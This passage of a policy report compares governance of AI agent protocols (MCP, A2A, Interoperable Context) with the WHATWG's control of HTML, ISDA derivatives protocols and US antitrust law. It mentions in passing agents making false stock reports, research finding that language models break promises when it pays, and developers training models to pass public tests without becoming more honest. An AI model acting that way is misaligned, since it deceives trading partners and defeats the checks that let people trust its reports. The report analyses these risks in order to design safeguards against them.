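Most of MCP's leads and Core Maintainers work for the largest companies. Apart from the two leads, there are six Core Maintainers, and five of them have come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, one from each. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*, for example, introduces Kurtis Van Gent of Google Cloud. This spread makes it hard for one company to win an ordinary vote alone. But Delimarsky, who holds a veto, works at Anthropic, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). An employee of one developer can therefore stop a change that all the others want, though this isn't evidence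 that anyone has done so.

Google handed the A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Unlike MCP's rules, A2A's governance rules from before its move to the Agentic AI Foundation explicitly gave seats to companies. Each company appointed one employee to a steering committee and could replace that employee at any time, which gave employers tighter control over their delegates than MCP's rules do. The committee decided by majority vote, and no one person had a veto.

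The A2A committee also had to choose a permanent way of filling its seats, such as elections, to take effect 18 months after the project began unless it picked another date. The 18 months end in December 2026 if counted from the handover in June 2025. If the committee chooses elections, smaller companies that use A2A could gain a say that the original rules did not give them.

### Why did MCP's agents group lose its powers?

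MCP's Agents Working Group became an interest group on 16 October 2026, according to Lane, who had been attending its meetings (*I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension*, 2026). Working groups make binding decisions within their field and can sponsor proposals, while interest groups can only make recommendations.

Judging by the groups' charters, an interest group was probably the natural form for the agents group. Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter*, dated 4 August 2026, charged the working group mainly with maintaining Tasks and finding out whether MCP needed a special extension for agents. The MCP working group on tasks and events has since taken over Tasks, which left the agents group with a question to study but no specification to maintain.

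After this seemingly administrative change, if the group concludes that agents do need an extension, it will have to persuade a working group to sponsor one or start a new working group. Even before October, the group's work was on formats. Its charter covered only what happens where two systems connect, and left out how an agent plans, what it remembers and which model it runs on.

### Interoperable Context

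The newest consortium has so far produced only a letter. On 7 December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion, which makes workplace software, published Interoperable Context (2026). They want customers to be able to move their "context" (instructions, documents, knowledge bases and reusable skills) between agents. They promise to adopt and extend existing standards, including MCP, and to develop new ones together where none exist. They invite others to join a working group, but set no timetable and do not explain how it will make decisions.

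They also allow for large exceptions. According to the letter, users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay private within one agent or platform, and developers may need to protect information about their models.

If the retailer moved its purchasing to another developer's agent, its ordering instructions and supplier contracts would move too, but the old agent's memories might not. If the supplier had twice falsely claimed to be out of stock, the new agent might have no record of it. A retailer would therefore be wise to keep its own record of broken promises, outside any agent.

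Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Anthropic's absence is the most striking, because the letter names a protocol that Anthropic started as one of the foundations for the work. But the list of signatories dates from launch day, so it does not show that any of these companies refused.

### How fast are the consortia?

The strongest claim for the developers is speed, and the dates mostly support it where formats are concerned.

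| Change | Proposed or launched | Released or final | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A version 1.0 | April 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 11 months |
| MCP without lasting connections ("stateless") | 18 June 2025 | 28 July 2026 | 13 months |
| Removal of three older MCP features begins | 14 April 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 3½ months |
| MCP extension for agent skills | 23 April 2026 | 13 September 2026 | Under 5 months |

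The stateless design took longest because it changed how every MCP client and server communicates. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, calls the version that contained it the protocol's biggest update since launch. Smaller changes took months, and the consortia also miss deadlines. Model Context Protocol's *Triggers and Events Charter*, from March 2026, set a target of the end of April for a proposal on how servers notify agents of events, but the proposal that became final is dated 5 October.

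Other companies also have to adopt a standard after it is published. A developer can change its own model overnight, but a new version of MCP doesn't help a retailer until the retailer and its software suppliers install it.

There is no comparable record for conduct standards. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months from its founding to announce its information-sharing agreement, and nearly three years to publish its brief on agent security. These delays show that having the right companies in one organisation is not enough to produce conduct standards, though they do not prove that developers would be slow to write them, since the forum was working on other problems.

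The Agentic AI Foundation is doing the work that comes closest to a conduct standard. All Things Open, a site about open-source software, reports that the foundation's commerce working group is defining acceptable use for transactions by agents. That definition could eventually cover the retailer that orders from five suppliers and cancels four of the orders. The site also reports that standards for delegating authority and maintaining trust between organisations do not yet exist. David Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board, told the site that the foundation most needed help with governance.

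### Would anyone have to obey?

Developers could put some conduct rules into effect immediately. For example, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum could use their agents' default instructions to specify who may release an agent from a promise, since such a rule worked in the group-chat experiments. No honest business would lose by it, and a common rule would let each agent predict what the others will do. A consortium is well suited to setting rules like this, which prevent mistakes that benefit nobody.

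Profitable cheating is harder to stop. Suppose the six members train their agents to refuse to report a false stock level. A supplier that wants to report one can then switch to a seventh developer's agent and profit at honest partners' expense, as in the disclosure game. The six would lose customers to the seventh, and each would be tempted to relax its training. The forum has no authority over a company outside it, and its members' three-year commitment covers funding and participation, not how their agents behave.

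The developers also lack a mandate from the businesses and people whose agents would have to follow the rules. When the Frontier Model Forum launched in 2023, its founders said they would establish an advisory board with diverse backgrounds within months. A forum page from 2024 still described a global advisory board as a future plan, and the current description of the forum's governance mentions only the board of member companies. MCP is more open, because anyone can bring an idea to a working group and maintainers must record their decisions and reasons. But the people who decide are chosen by other maintainers, and neither the retailer nor the supplier can vote them out.

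An agreement among rivals might also benefit them more than it benefits their customers. For instance, all six forum members could agree that their agents will never switch a customer to a competitor's cheaper service. Competition law limits such deals, and MCP's groups hold every meeting under an antitrust policy.

Members can leave any of these consortia, but abandoning a shared technical format is riskier than abandoning a conduct agreement. MCP's specification has an open licence, so dissatisfied companies could copy it and develop their own version, much as browser makers once formed a group called WHATWG to develop web standards outside the W3C. That possibility gives the Lead Maintainers a reason to listen, but a company that changes the format risks losing its connection to everyone who stays. If a developer abandons a conduct agreement, its agents can still use MCP and A2A and trade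 with the agents of companies that follow the agreement.

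## What happened when browser makers left the web's standards body?

Browser makers started the WHATWG in 2004 to protest against the W3C, which then controlled HTML, the language of web pages. By 2019 the W3C had agreed to leave HTML to the browser makers. The dispute shows how much power companies gain over a standard when only they can implement it, and how they then use that power.

### The vote in San Jose

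By 2004 the W3C had not updated HTML for more than four years. It was working on XHTML 2, a successor built on XML, a stricter format in which a missing quotation mark is an error. According to *HTML5 for Web Designers*, XHTML 2 would not have been compatible with existing web pages. The browser makers Mozilla and Opera wanted to keep old pages working and extend HTML itself with features for web applications. Their joint paper, as quoted by SitePoint, warned of a "rising threat of single-vendor solutions" if nobody developed a shared solution.

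They put the idea to a W3C workshop of about 60 people in San Jose that June. W3C (2004) reports that 8 participants voted for extending HTML and 11 against, and that a second wording lost 8 to 14. The polls weren't binding, but the W3C said it did not intend to put resources into the idea. Ian Hickson, who made the proposal for Opera, wrote that all the browser makers present favoured something like it but other members easily outnumbered them, as W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* records.

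Two days after the workshop, the WHATWG announced itself as a "loose, unofficial, and open collaboration" of browser makers and interested parties. Its founders came from Apple, Mozilla and Opera, according to WHATWG's *FAQ*. They had already been working on specifications by private email for several months, and WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004) said they still intended to submit the results to a standards organisation.

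In October 2006 the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, wrote that its own attempt to move the world to XML "didn't work". Most people who produced HTML had not moved, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Reinventing HTML*, "largely because the browsers didn't complain". Browsers still displayed untidy pages, so people had little reason to write tidy ones. Berners-Lee now wanted HTML to evolve incrementally, as Mozilla and Opera had proposed. In *Victory*, van Kesteren (2006) welcomed the change on behalf of the WHATWG's side.

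### One language, two texts

The W3C started a new HTML group in 2007. Its charter called for convergence with the WHATWG, although the WHATWG complained in *W3C restarts HTML effort* that nobody had contacted it during the drafting. In April, Stachowiak (2007), writing for Apple, Mozilla and Opera, asked the new group to start from the WHATWG's text, call it HTML 5 and make Hickson, who had led the WHATWG's work, its editor. The group polled its participants, and 102 answered. Connolly (2007), one of the chairs, found "a critical mass of support" but "not quite consensus". The chairs went ahead, and the W3C took up the work it had declined to fund three years earlier.

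The W3C wanted to finish the text and publish a fixed version, but Hickson wanted to keep editing it because people kept asking for new features. In January 2011 he dropped the version number and, in *HTML is the new HTML5*, called the WHATWG's document a "living standard". Many web developers objected in the comments. One wanted a stable text to cite in contracts, and others asked how they could test a website against a standard that kept changing. A commenter who worked at Opera replied that browser makers had no use for fixed versions.

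Both sides had a point, and businesses that use agents would face the same conflict. A developer wants the latest text, with its errors corrected, but a retailer and a supplier whose contract names a version of A2A need that version to stay unchanged.

In July 2012 the WHATWG and the W3C appointed separate editors. Hickson (2012) explained in *Administrivia* that the WHATWG would go on correcting and extending HTML while the W3C produced a snapshot. Scripts copied the existing bug reports so that each organisation had its own set. A reply to *Administrivia* noted that the two texts already differed in their requirements for page authors, so a page could comply with one and violate the other.

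Hickson's authority caused friction. *Operation convergence* (2013) lists four features, including an element for marking dates and times, over which he had "put his foot down" against objectors.

### What changed in 2017?

The WHATWG had no formal governance for its first 13 years and no patent policy of its own. A company could therefore help write a feature into HTML and later demand royalties from everyone who built it. Lawson and Foliot point out in *HTML as a Living Standard* that the W3C's version offered more protection because it was covered by a royalty-free patent policy. SuikaWiki, a Japanese reference site, says Microsoft stayed out of the WHATWG because the group had no such policy.

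Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla dealt with both problems at the end of 2017. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* describes a binding promise contributors must now make to license any patents covering their contributions free of charge. WHATWG had given up fixed versions six years earlier, but for legal reasons the editor now publishes a frozen copy, called a Review Draft, about every six months. Participants then have a set period to exclude particular patents, and the process produces broader licensing promises than those attached to individual contributions.

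The four companies also signed WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017), which gives them "final say in all matters regarding the WHATWG". Opera, one of the founders, did not get a seat. By then it had replaced its own browser engine (the software that turns HTML into a visible page) with Google's.

In April 2018, the W3C was preparing to approve its own version 4.1 of the DOM, the interface through which programs read and change a web page. All four companies in the alliance opposed it. Although the W3C had hundreds of other members, the text did not advance, according to ZDNet's *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* (2019).

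The W3C and the WHATWG ended their dispute with an agreement in May 2019. The W3C said that having two competing specifications was "generally harmful for the community". Under the agreement (W3C, 2019), the WHATWG develops HTML and the DOM, and the W3C abandoned DOM 4.1 and HTML 5.3. The W3C can endorse a WHATWG Review Draft as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard. If the W3C objects to a draft and a long series of discussions fails to resolve the objection, it may publish a different version, and the WHATWG may then end the agreement. Most of the terms are not legally binding, and either side can leave with nine months' notice.

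The W3C's endorsement comes late. In its *Call for Review*, the W3C proposed the WHATWG's DOM draft of 18 June 2019 as a Recommendation and invited comments until 25 June 2020, when the draft was a year old. The arrangement has still lasted, and the W3C has transferred six more specifications to the WHATWG (W3C, 2021).

### How does a change get into HTML?

Suppose a publisher of academic books wants browsers to support a footnote element. The publisher can propose one without paying a fee, but has to sign the patent promise before contributing substantial text.

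The proposal then needs support from at least two implementers, in practice companies that make browser engines. The WHATWG's checklist for changes to HTML adds that no implementer should be opposed. Support doesn't oblige a company to build anything, so the WHATWG's Working Mode, its guide to daily work, recommends looking for companies that want to implement the feature soon and for a prototype already in development.

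Next, someone writes tests, usually for a shared public collection called web-platform-tests. A test for the footnote element might load a page with two notes and check that the browser numbers them in order. Contributors file a bug report against every engine that fails. The editor of the HTML standard, the only person allowed to change the text, then adds the element.

If the editor refuses, the publisher can appeal to the Steering Group if it thinks several engines would support footnotes. WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* lets that group overrule or remove an editor, so an editor has less power than MCP's Lead Maintainers, who hold a veto. Votes in the group need a two-thirds majority, which is three of its four members, so two companies can block a decision. All members must agree to admit a new one.

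The WHATWG also has an optional process for larger features, with stages numbered from 0 (a description of the problem) to 4 (a finished part of the standard). WHATWG (2025) reported that after more than a year, one proposal had reached stage 4, one was at stage 3 and six were at stages 1 or 2. The labels can confuse outsiders. Engineers at Igalia, a company that works on browsers, discussed a case in which people mistook a stage 1 proposal for a unilateral move by Google.

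### Why did the browser makers win?

One explanation is that the browser makers had the better design in 2004. Website owners cared about compatibility with old pages, and XHTML 2 offered none. On this account, the W3C lost control because it backed the wrong technology, and a standards body with better judgement might have kept it.

The DOM dispute of 2018 is harder to explain by the quality of the specifications. According to SuikaWiki, the W3C was then copying the WHATWG's specifications and publishing them with its own edits, which Hickson called plagiarism, so the two versions can hardly have differed much in quality. But the W3C had no one to implement its version, because the companies that made the major browser engines had all refused. A standards body with hundreds of members and formal ownership of a format can still lose to the few companies whose products have to use it.

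The case also offers some evidence on how to make products compatible. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) acknowledges earlier failures. In 2007 the WHATWG changed how browsers write out preformatted text. Opera adopted the change in 2012 and Mozilla in 2016, but Mozilla reversed it after finding that it broke existing pages. Browsers also ignored two interfaces for a decade, and when the WHATWG removed them, it discovered that Apple's engine had just added them.

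Late in 2016 the WHATWG began encouraging contributors to HTML to supply tests and file browser bugs with each change that affected browsers. Three months later, participants said that some browsers had changes ready before the new text was final, whereas previously a browser maker could have taken years even to object. After one correction, three of the four engines had already fixed the bug. This evidence is specific, but it comes from people who ran the process, and the WHATWG published no count of incompatibilities before and after. Tests and bug reports probably deserve more of the credit than continuous editing, because the WHATWG was already editing its text continuously when the earlier failures happened.

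### Who has no vote?

Only a company that develops a major browser engine and distributes it widely can join the Steering Group. In March 2026 the WHATWG still listed representatives from the original four companies, but they now have only three engines between them. Microsoft rebuilt its browser on Google's engine in 2020, and the checklist now includes bug reports for only Google's, Mozilla's and Apple's engines. A company in Microsoft's position might not qualify if it applied today. Because the rule requires two engine makers in favour and none opposed, any one of the three can hold up the footnote element.

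Everyone else can join the discussion, but their proposals have to wait until an engine maker is interested. The WHATWG labels such proposals "needs implementer interest" in its public list of issues, as it did in April 2024 with a proposal about custom page elements. Even if thousands of the publisher's readers wanted footnotes, its proposal could keep that label for years.

The dependence is more serious for people with disabilities. A blind reader's software can describe a page properly only if the browser passes on the right information, and the reader cannot fix a browser that doesn't. The W3C has groups that review standards for accessibility, and the 2019 agreement encourages reviewers to raise problems directly with the WHATWG. They can also ask the W3C's technical architecture group for non-binding advice. If the WHATWG still disagrees, the W3C can withhold its endorsement, but browser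 makers can still ship the feature. The Steering Group's contract says its members owe no fiduciary duty to participants, so a reviewer could not sue them for putting their own interests first.

Users have some power because browser makers compete for them, and a browser that displays pages badly will lose some. That pressure works best on faults that many users notice, and a browser may lose few users over a fault that affects only blind readers.

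### Would the WHATWG's rules work for agents?

These practices would work well for message formats. Several companies build software for A2A and MCP, and anyone can send a test message and check whether the reply follows the specification. Bug reports about the many Agent Cards that API Evangelist found unreadable would be a sensible start. MCP already requires a prototype and a conformance test for each change. It could also require support from two developers that have each built the feature independently, which would show that the specification is clear enough for a second company to follow.

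The conduct of AI agents is different, first because outsiders can't see enough of it. Anyone can open the same page in three browsers and compare the results, but an agent's false stock report looks just like a true one, and developers keep their models' weights private. Public tests could help a little, but a developer could train its model to pass them without making it any more honest in a real negotiation.

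Browser makers and AI developers also have different incentives. A browser maker that departs from the HTML standard mostly hurts itself, because pages break for its own users, whereas an AI developer whose agents hide stock may gain customers.

The WHATWG also has a rule against writing "fiction", so its standard must match what browsers do or will soon do. When browsers disagree, it may adopt the majority's behavior. This suits a format, where agreeing on an answer usually matters more than which answer is chosen. But Shi and colleagues found that language models often break their promises when doing so benefits them, so a conduct standard has to require better behavior than current practice. A developer whose customers benefit from those broken promises could withhold its support for the standard.

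XHTML is in some ways a closer precedent for a conduct standard than HTML. The W3C asked millions of page authors to take more care for the good of the web, but browsers still displayed careless pages, so authors had little reason to change. Likewise, an agent that breaks its promises will have little reason to change if other agents keep accepting new ones.

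## Could contracts bind AI developers as they bind banks?

Merchants in some trades agree by contract to follow shared rules, take disputes to their own arbitrators and shut out anyone who ignores a ruling. Legal scholars call this private ordering, and banks use a version of it for derivatives. It could probably hold businesses to their agents' visible promises, such as delivery dates, but banks accepted the most demanding terms only under pressure from regulators.

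### Diamonds and cotton

Diamond dealers often sell on credit, with little paperwork. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how dealers in New York enforce these deals without the courts. Members of their club agree to take disputes to its arbitrators. If a dealer doesn't pay an award, the club can tell other members and diamond exchanges abroad, and can suspend or expel the dealer. Someone who hopes to trade for decades loses far more from these penalties than from paying for one parcel of stones.

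Cotton merchants and mills have had a similar system since the mid-1800s. Bernstein writes in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* that their tribunals work quickly and cheaply and give written reasons, and that losers usually pay promptly. Most disputes never reach a tribunal. A merchant who feels cheated may refuse to deal with the other side for a while, or spread a little gossip, and then resume normal trade. Bernstein adds that forgiving a breach is less risky in this system than in the public courts, where American commercial law takes account of how the parties have behaved before, so a merchant who lets one late shipment pass may weaken its claim over the next.

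Agents would need some of that tolerance, because some late deliveries are accidents. But both trades were close-knit, and many New York diamond dealers belonged to the same religious community, so expulsion damaged their social ties as well as their income. Two agents that meet once on the open web have no such ties. Derivatives are a better test, because thousands of firms in dozens of countries trade them.

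### One letter instead of two million

Two banks sign the ISDA Master Agreement once, and each later trade between them needs only a short confirmation of the amount, price and dates. If one bank defaults, the agreement lets the other end all their trades at once and settle them as a single sum.

Firms used to change such terms by negotiating with each trading partner. Under an ISDA protocol, a firm sends ISDA one signed adherence letter, which amends its contracts with every other firm that has signed. The "Big Bang" protocol of 2009 was open from 12 March to 7 April, and ISDA (2009) counted over 2,000 signatories. Those firms form about two million possible pairs, and although most pairs never trade, the protocol still replaced many separate negotiations.

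The protocol dealt with credit default swaps, in which a seller pays a buyer if a third party, such as a company, suffers a "credit event" like bankruptcy. Before the protocol, each buyer sent its own notices to each seller, and any seller could dispute that the event had happened. A bank that had bought protection from one firm and sold it to another could therefore owe money on one contract while it was still arguing over the other.

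ISDA's *Big Bang Protocol* (2009) let Determinations Committees decide whether a company's bankruptcy or other credit event triggers payment on credit default swaps. Their rulings bind every contract on the new terms. If payment is due, an auction of the company's debt usually sets the amount. If the debt fetches 40 cents on the dollar, the seller of $10 million of protection pays $6 million.

### How does a committee rule?

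Each of the five committees covers one region of the world. Any firm with a standard credit derivative can submit a question, along with public evidence, and the committee takes it up if enough members agree. Under the original design, ten dealers (mostly large banks) and five non-dealers, such as investment funds, had votes. A ruling on a credit event needs 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15. ISDA (2012) presented this threshold as a safeguard against both buyers and sellers of protection.

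Fewer firms now want to serve on the Determinations Committees. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight dealers and three non-dealers with votes in four of the five regions. If all eleven members vote, a ruling in those regions needs nine votes, so the dealers are one vote short of deciding alone and any three members can block a ruling.

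A blocked question goes to three independent people with relevant experience, who hear written and oral arguments and must decide on a set timetable. Their decision is binding too. This external review had happened only four times by April 2024, according to ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), which it commissioned from the law firm Linklaters. The committees had received 142 questions in the previous five years. They answered about 20% within a week and 57% within 30 days, a pace few courts could match, though a few questions took months.

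### Do the dealers vote in their own interest?

The firms that decide whether a credit event has happened often hold contracts that pay out if it has. The legal scholar Dan Awrey, whom Linklaters quotes, called this a "potentially fatal structural flaw" and warned that dealers might "vote their book".

Defenders of the committees reply that the people who vote are lawyers, who are separate from the trading desks and have their own professional duties. They also argue that one member can't determine a committee's decision and that most decisions are unanimous. Their best argument is that decisions set precedents, so a bank that stretches a definition today because it has bought protection may lose from the same reading next year, when it has sold some.

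Since 2016 each member has also had to keep written policies on conflicts of interest. Linklaters found these rules weak because they let a voter know the bank's own position and don't stop traders from lobbying the voter. The committees' secretary doesn't check whether members follow their policies, and other firms in the market can't tell, although members do answer to financial regulators. One regulator pointed out that the banks that manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, also had conflict policies.

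Linklaters reported broad agreement that the committees usually reach the right answer. But nine of the organisations it consulted were committee members, and ISDA had asked it not to review the substance of any decision. We therefore can't tell from the review whether members have voted for their own profit. It does show that regulators were worried, and most of those interviewed named conflicts of interest as their main concern.

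Reform has been slow. In July 2025 the committees created a separate governance committee of 18 firms, which can change the rules but has no part in rulings, as ISDA's chief executive explains in *Strengthening DC Governance* (O'Malia, 2025). That October it voted to look for a new administrator, on the premise that the process would "generally remove market participant decision making" (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee minutes, 2025).

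ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global Market Intelligence had won the contract, and called the company independent. S&P Global also has a seat on the governance committee, although the committee planned to keep infrastructure firms like S&P out of the group that wrote the criteria. The appointment doesn't change who votes, so seventeen years after the Big Bang, banks still rule on events that affect their own contracts. Changing that would take a 30-day public consultation and a supermajority vote, according to the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026).

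### Signing under pressure

Signatories to the Big Bang protocol got something they wanted, whereas signatories to the Resolution Stay Protocols gave up the right to end their contracts as soon as a bank gets into trouble. If every trading partner of a failing bank uses that right at once, the bank collapses before regulators can wind it down in an orderly way. Many countries' laws impose a short delay, called a stay, but these laws may not bind a foreign firm whose contract is under foreign law.

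In November 2013 the German, British and Swiss authorities and a US regulator wrote to ISDA asking it to revise its master agreements, according to BaFin's *Joint initiative on derivatives* (2013). Eleven months later ISDA (2014) announced that 18 major banks would accept stays across borders. It had worked closely with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. FSB (2014) called on other firms with large derivatives exposures to sign the agreement by the end of 2015, and its members promised regulatory action to support this. By November 2015, 21 of the world's most important banks had signed a broader version of the agreement that also covered securities lending and similar deals, according to FSB (2015).

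Investment funds held back. JD Supra's *Orderly Unwinding* explains that they had to consider their duties to investors before giving up a useful right for nothing. Federal Reserve (2017) then required the biggest banks to write stays into their contracts, and accepted the ISDA protocol as one way to do it. The rule didn't apply directly to the banks' customers. But the banks could no longer trade on the old terms, so customers had to accept the new ones or take their business elsewhere, as JD Supra's *QFC Rule and Resolution Stay Protocol* explains. ISDA (2018) published another protocol to help firms comply with the US rules.

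| Protocol | What signatories accepted | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bang (2009) | Committee rulings and auctions | Over 2,000 by April 2009 |
| Resolution Stay (2014) | A delay before ending derivatives with a failing bank | 18 banks at launch |
| Universal Resolution Stay (2015) | The same, extended to securities financing | 21 banks at launch; 400 parties by November 2024 |
| Benchmark fallbacks (2020) | A replacement if LIBOR or a similar rate disappears | Over 5,900 by January 2021 |

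The last figure comes from O'Malia (2021), *Countdown to New Fallbacks*, and the figure of 400 from ISDA (2015), a page ISDA last updated in November 2024. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the protocols concerned different contracts and firms could accept stays in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the two games described earlier. Both sides of a contract need a replacement for a discontinued interest rate, so agreeing on one is mostly a coordination problem. A fund that accepts a stay gives up an advantage for the sake of the financial system, and would rather others did so instead.

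Even the fallbacks had help from a regulator. According to JD Supra (2020), an official at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that the agency would ask "hard questions" of regulated firms that hadn't signed.

The Big Bang protocol took effect less than four weeks after it opened. The stays took more than five years, from the regulators' letter in November 2013 to the first US compliance date in January 2019.

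### A contract for agents

A similar scheme for agents would need signatures from the businesses that trade and from the developers behind their agents. ISDA's protocols don't have this complication, because a bank signs for itself. The letter might contain these terms:

- A business honours what its agent accepts, up to a limit that it publishes.
- A supplier pays a fixed sum for each case that arrives late, and a buyer pays for stock held back for an order it cancels.
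- A business answers for false statements its agent makes about stock or capacity, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.
- Both businesses keep signed copies of all messages, and each developer keeps a record of which model was running and what instructions it had.
- Everyone accepts the rulings of a panel, which can draw on deposits and suspend signatories.

Developers shouldn't sit on the panel, because they would be judging their competitors. The trading businesses shouldn't sit on it either. The argument from precedent works for banks because they both buy and sell protection. A supermarket chain, by contrast, is nearly always the one waiting for a delivery, so it would consistently gain from strict rules on lateness. An agent scheme could start with an independent panel, which the derivatives market is still trying to create.

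Suppose the bottled-water supplier has left a deposit of $10,000, and the letter sets the charge at $2 per case per day. Its agent promises 1,000 cases on Thursday and 1,000 on Friday, but all 2,000 arrive on Friday. The retailer submits the signed schedule and its loading-bay record. A clerk could compare the two and release $2,000 from the deposit within a day. If the supplier replies that its lorry came on Thursday but the gate was locked, one arbitrator could check the lorry's location data. A $2,000 dispute is too small to justify the cost of three experts and a hearing. Even in derivatives, members of the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) worried in February that external review had become too expensive and adversarial.

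The supplier's agent had also said that the warehouse was empty. Suppose the warehouse actually held 1,500 cases, which the supplier sold to someone else at a higher price. The retailer may suspect this if a rival shop receives the same brand on Saturday, but the proof is in the supplier's records, which also show its other customers' names and the prices they paid.

The Determinations Committees face a similar problem, because they can rule only on evidence that is public or that they can publish, and a growing share of corporate lending is private. In February their governance committee discussed letting them read confidential loan documents under non-disclosure agreements, but members worried about giving committee firms information that the rest of the market lacked. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) has since told the committees to draft a rule for receiving such evidence.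 An agent panel could have a neutral auditor read the warehouse records and report only whether the statement about stock was true. A supplier that refused the auditor would lose the case.

None of this helps a retailer that never suspects the lie. The scheme would need random audits, and if they caught one false stock report in ten, the penalty would have to be at least ten times the gain from lying. Deposits can't easily reach that level, because English and American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed sums far out of proportion to the interest they protect. Suspension can hurt more, although competition law limits agreements among firms to boycott someone. Insurance, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's memo also recommends, could replace the deposit for small suppliers. An insurer would have reason to charge more for an agent with a record of lost cases.

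If the supplier gave the model honest instructions and the model still misreported the stock, the supplier could, after paying, use the developer's record to claim the money back from the developer. This is the part of the scheme that would bind developers, and they would probably resist it most, since one faulty model could produce thousands of claims.

Such a fault also most closely resembles a credit event such as a bankruptcy, a single fact on which thousands of contracts depend. If an update caused one developer's agents to misreport stock for a month, the panel could establish that once, and every affected retailer could rely on the ruling. A late lorry matters only to two companies, so a dispute over it calls for something more like a cotton tribunal.

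### How far does the comparison with banks hold?

The stay protocol could start with 18 banks because so many other firms traded with them. A fund that wants derivatives usually needs a large bank. The leading AI developers are also few, and they could require businesses to sign the letter before using their agents to trade. But a supplier that dislikes the letter can download an open-weight model and run its own agent. Large buyers have more leverage over suppliers than developers do. If a big supermarket chain told its purchasing agents to deal only with signatories, most of its suppliers would sign.

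The chain might then try to escape the terms that bind it, such as the charge for cancelled orders. The Big Bang protocol let any two signatories agree to exclude a particular trade. Banks of similar size can bargain over such an exception, but a bottling company could hardly refuse one to its biggest customer. The letter for agents should therefore forbid opt-outs from the conduct terms.

Banks are also easier to find again, because they trade with one another every day, hold licences and answer to supervisors. A dishonest business could let its agent cheat for a week, close its account and return under a new name. Suspension works only if each agent's identity can be traced to a legally responsible person, a link the registry proposed by Hadfield and colleagues would provide. Deposits depend less on identity, since a third party already holds the money when the business disappears.

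Establishing the facts would be harder too. Lawyers have spent years refining the specific definitions of credit events, and the committees still sometimes need months to decide. "Misleading" has no comparable definition for a negotiating agent. A supplier's agent that says "we may struggle to deliver before Thursday" while the warehouse is full has said nothing plainly false. The first version of a letter should probably cover only dates, quantities and prices, not such hints.

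Contracts have one clear advantage over national law because they cross borders. Mark Carney, then chair of the FSB, said the stay protocol closed off risks that statutes could not, because statutes stop at the border. A Chinese supplier and an American retailer could sign the same letter without either government adopting the other's rules, and courts in both countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958. However, none of the 18 banks that launched the stay protocol was Chinese. They came from the United States, Europe and Japan, where regulators had already agreed on what they wanted.

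## When does agreement among competing developers break antitrust law?

Many of the businesses and developers that would have to sign a contract for agents compete with one another. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, limits what competitors may agree on. It gives them wide latitude to adopt a common message format and some latitude to adopt a rule against lying. Competitors who agree on prices almost always break the law, and those who agree to shut out a rival run a serious risk of breaking it.

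### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most business deals, since a retailer that orders cases of water from one supplier can no longer buy those cases from another. Courts therefore strike down only unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without considering any justification. The main examples are fixing prices, limiting output and dividing up customers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's reason, that such agreements are very likely to harm competition.

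Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, usually by proving that the companies have power over some market. The defendants can respond by showing that the agreement has a benefit, such as creating a common format that lets customers combine products from different companies. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

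Courts may not count safety as a benefit of an agreement among competitors. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Developers would therefore struggle to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself makes agents dangerous.

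Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. Developers whose illegal agreement cost a rival $10 million would owe it $30 million plus legal fees.

Congress has softened these rules for joint ventures and standards bodies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 extended an earlier law on joint research to joint production. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If a venture notifies the government within 90 days of signing its agreement and is later found to have broken antitrust law, it owes its victims only their actual losses. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 offered the same two protections to bodies that write voluntary consensus standards, if they have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal.

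The 2004 Act does not protect companies that take part in a qualifying standards body. If such a body adopted a rule that unlawfully harmed a small developer, the body might owe single damages, while the large developers whose employees wrote the rule could owe triple damages. It is unclear whether MCP's maintainers would qualify as such a body, because they choose their own successors and two of them hold a veto.

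### A boiler part and a plastic pipe

Two U.S. Supreme Court cases show how a standards body and its members can be liable. The first is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The society (ASME) writes safety codes, and 46 states had adopted its boiler code. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971, one of its important customers switched to Hydrolevel, a newer company whose device included a time delay.

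John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied, and worded it to draw a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. An ASME employee followed the usual routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who answered it.

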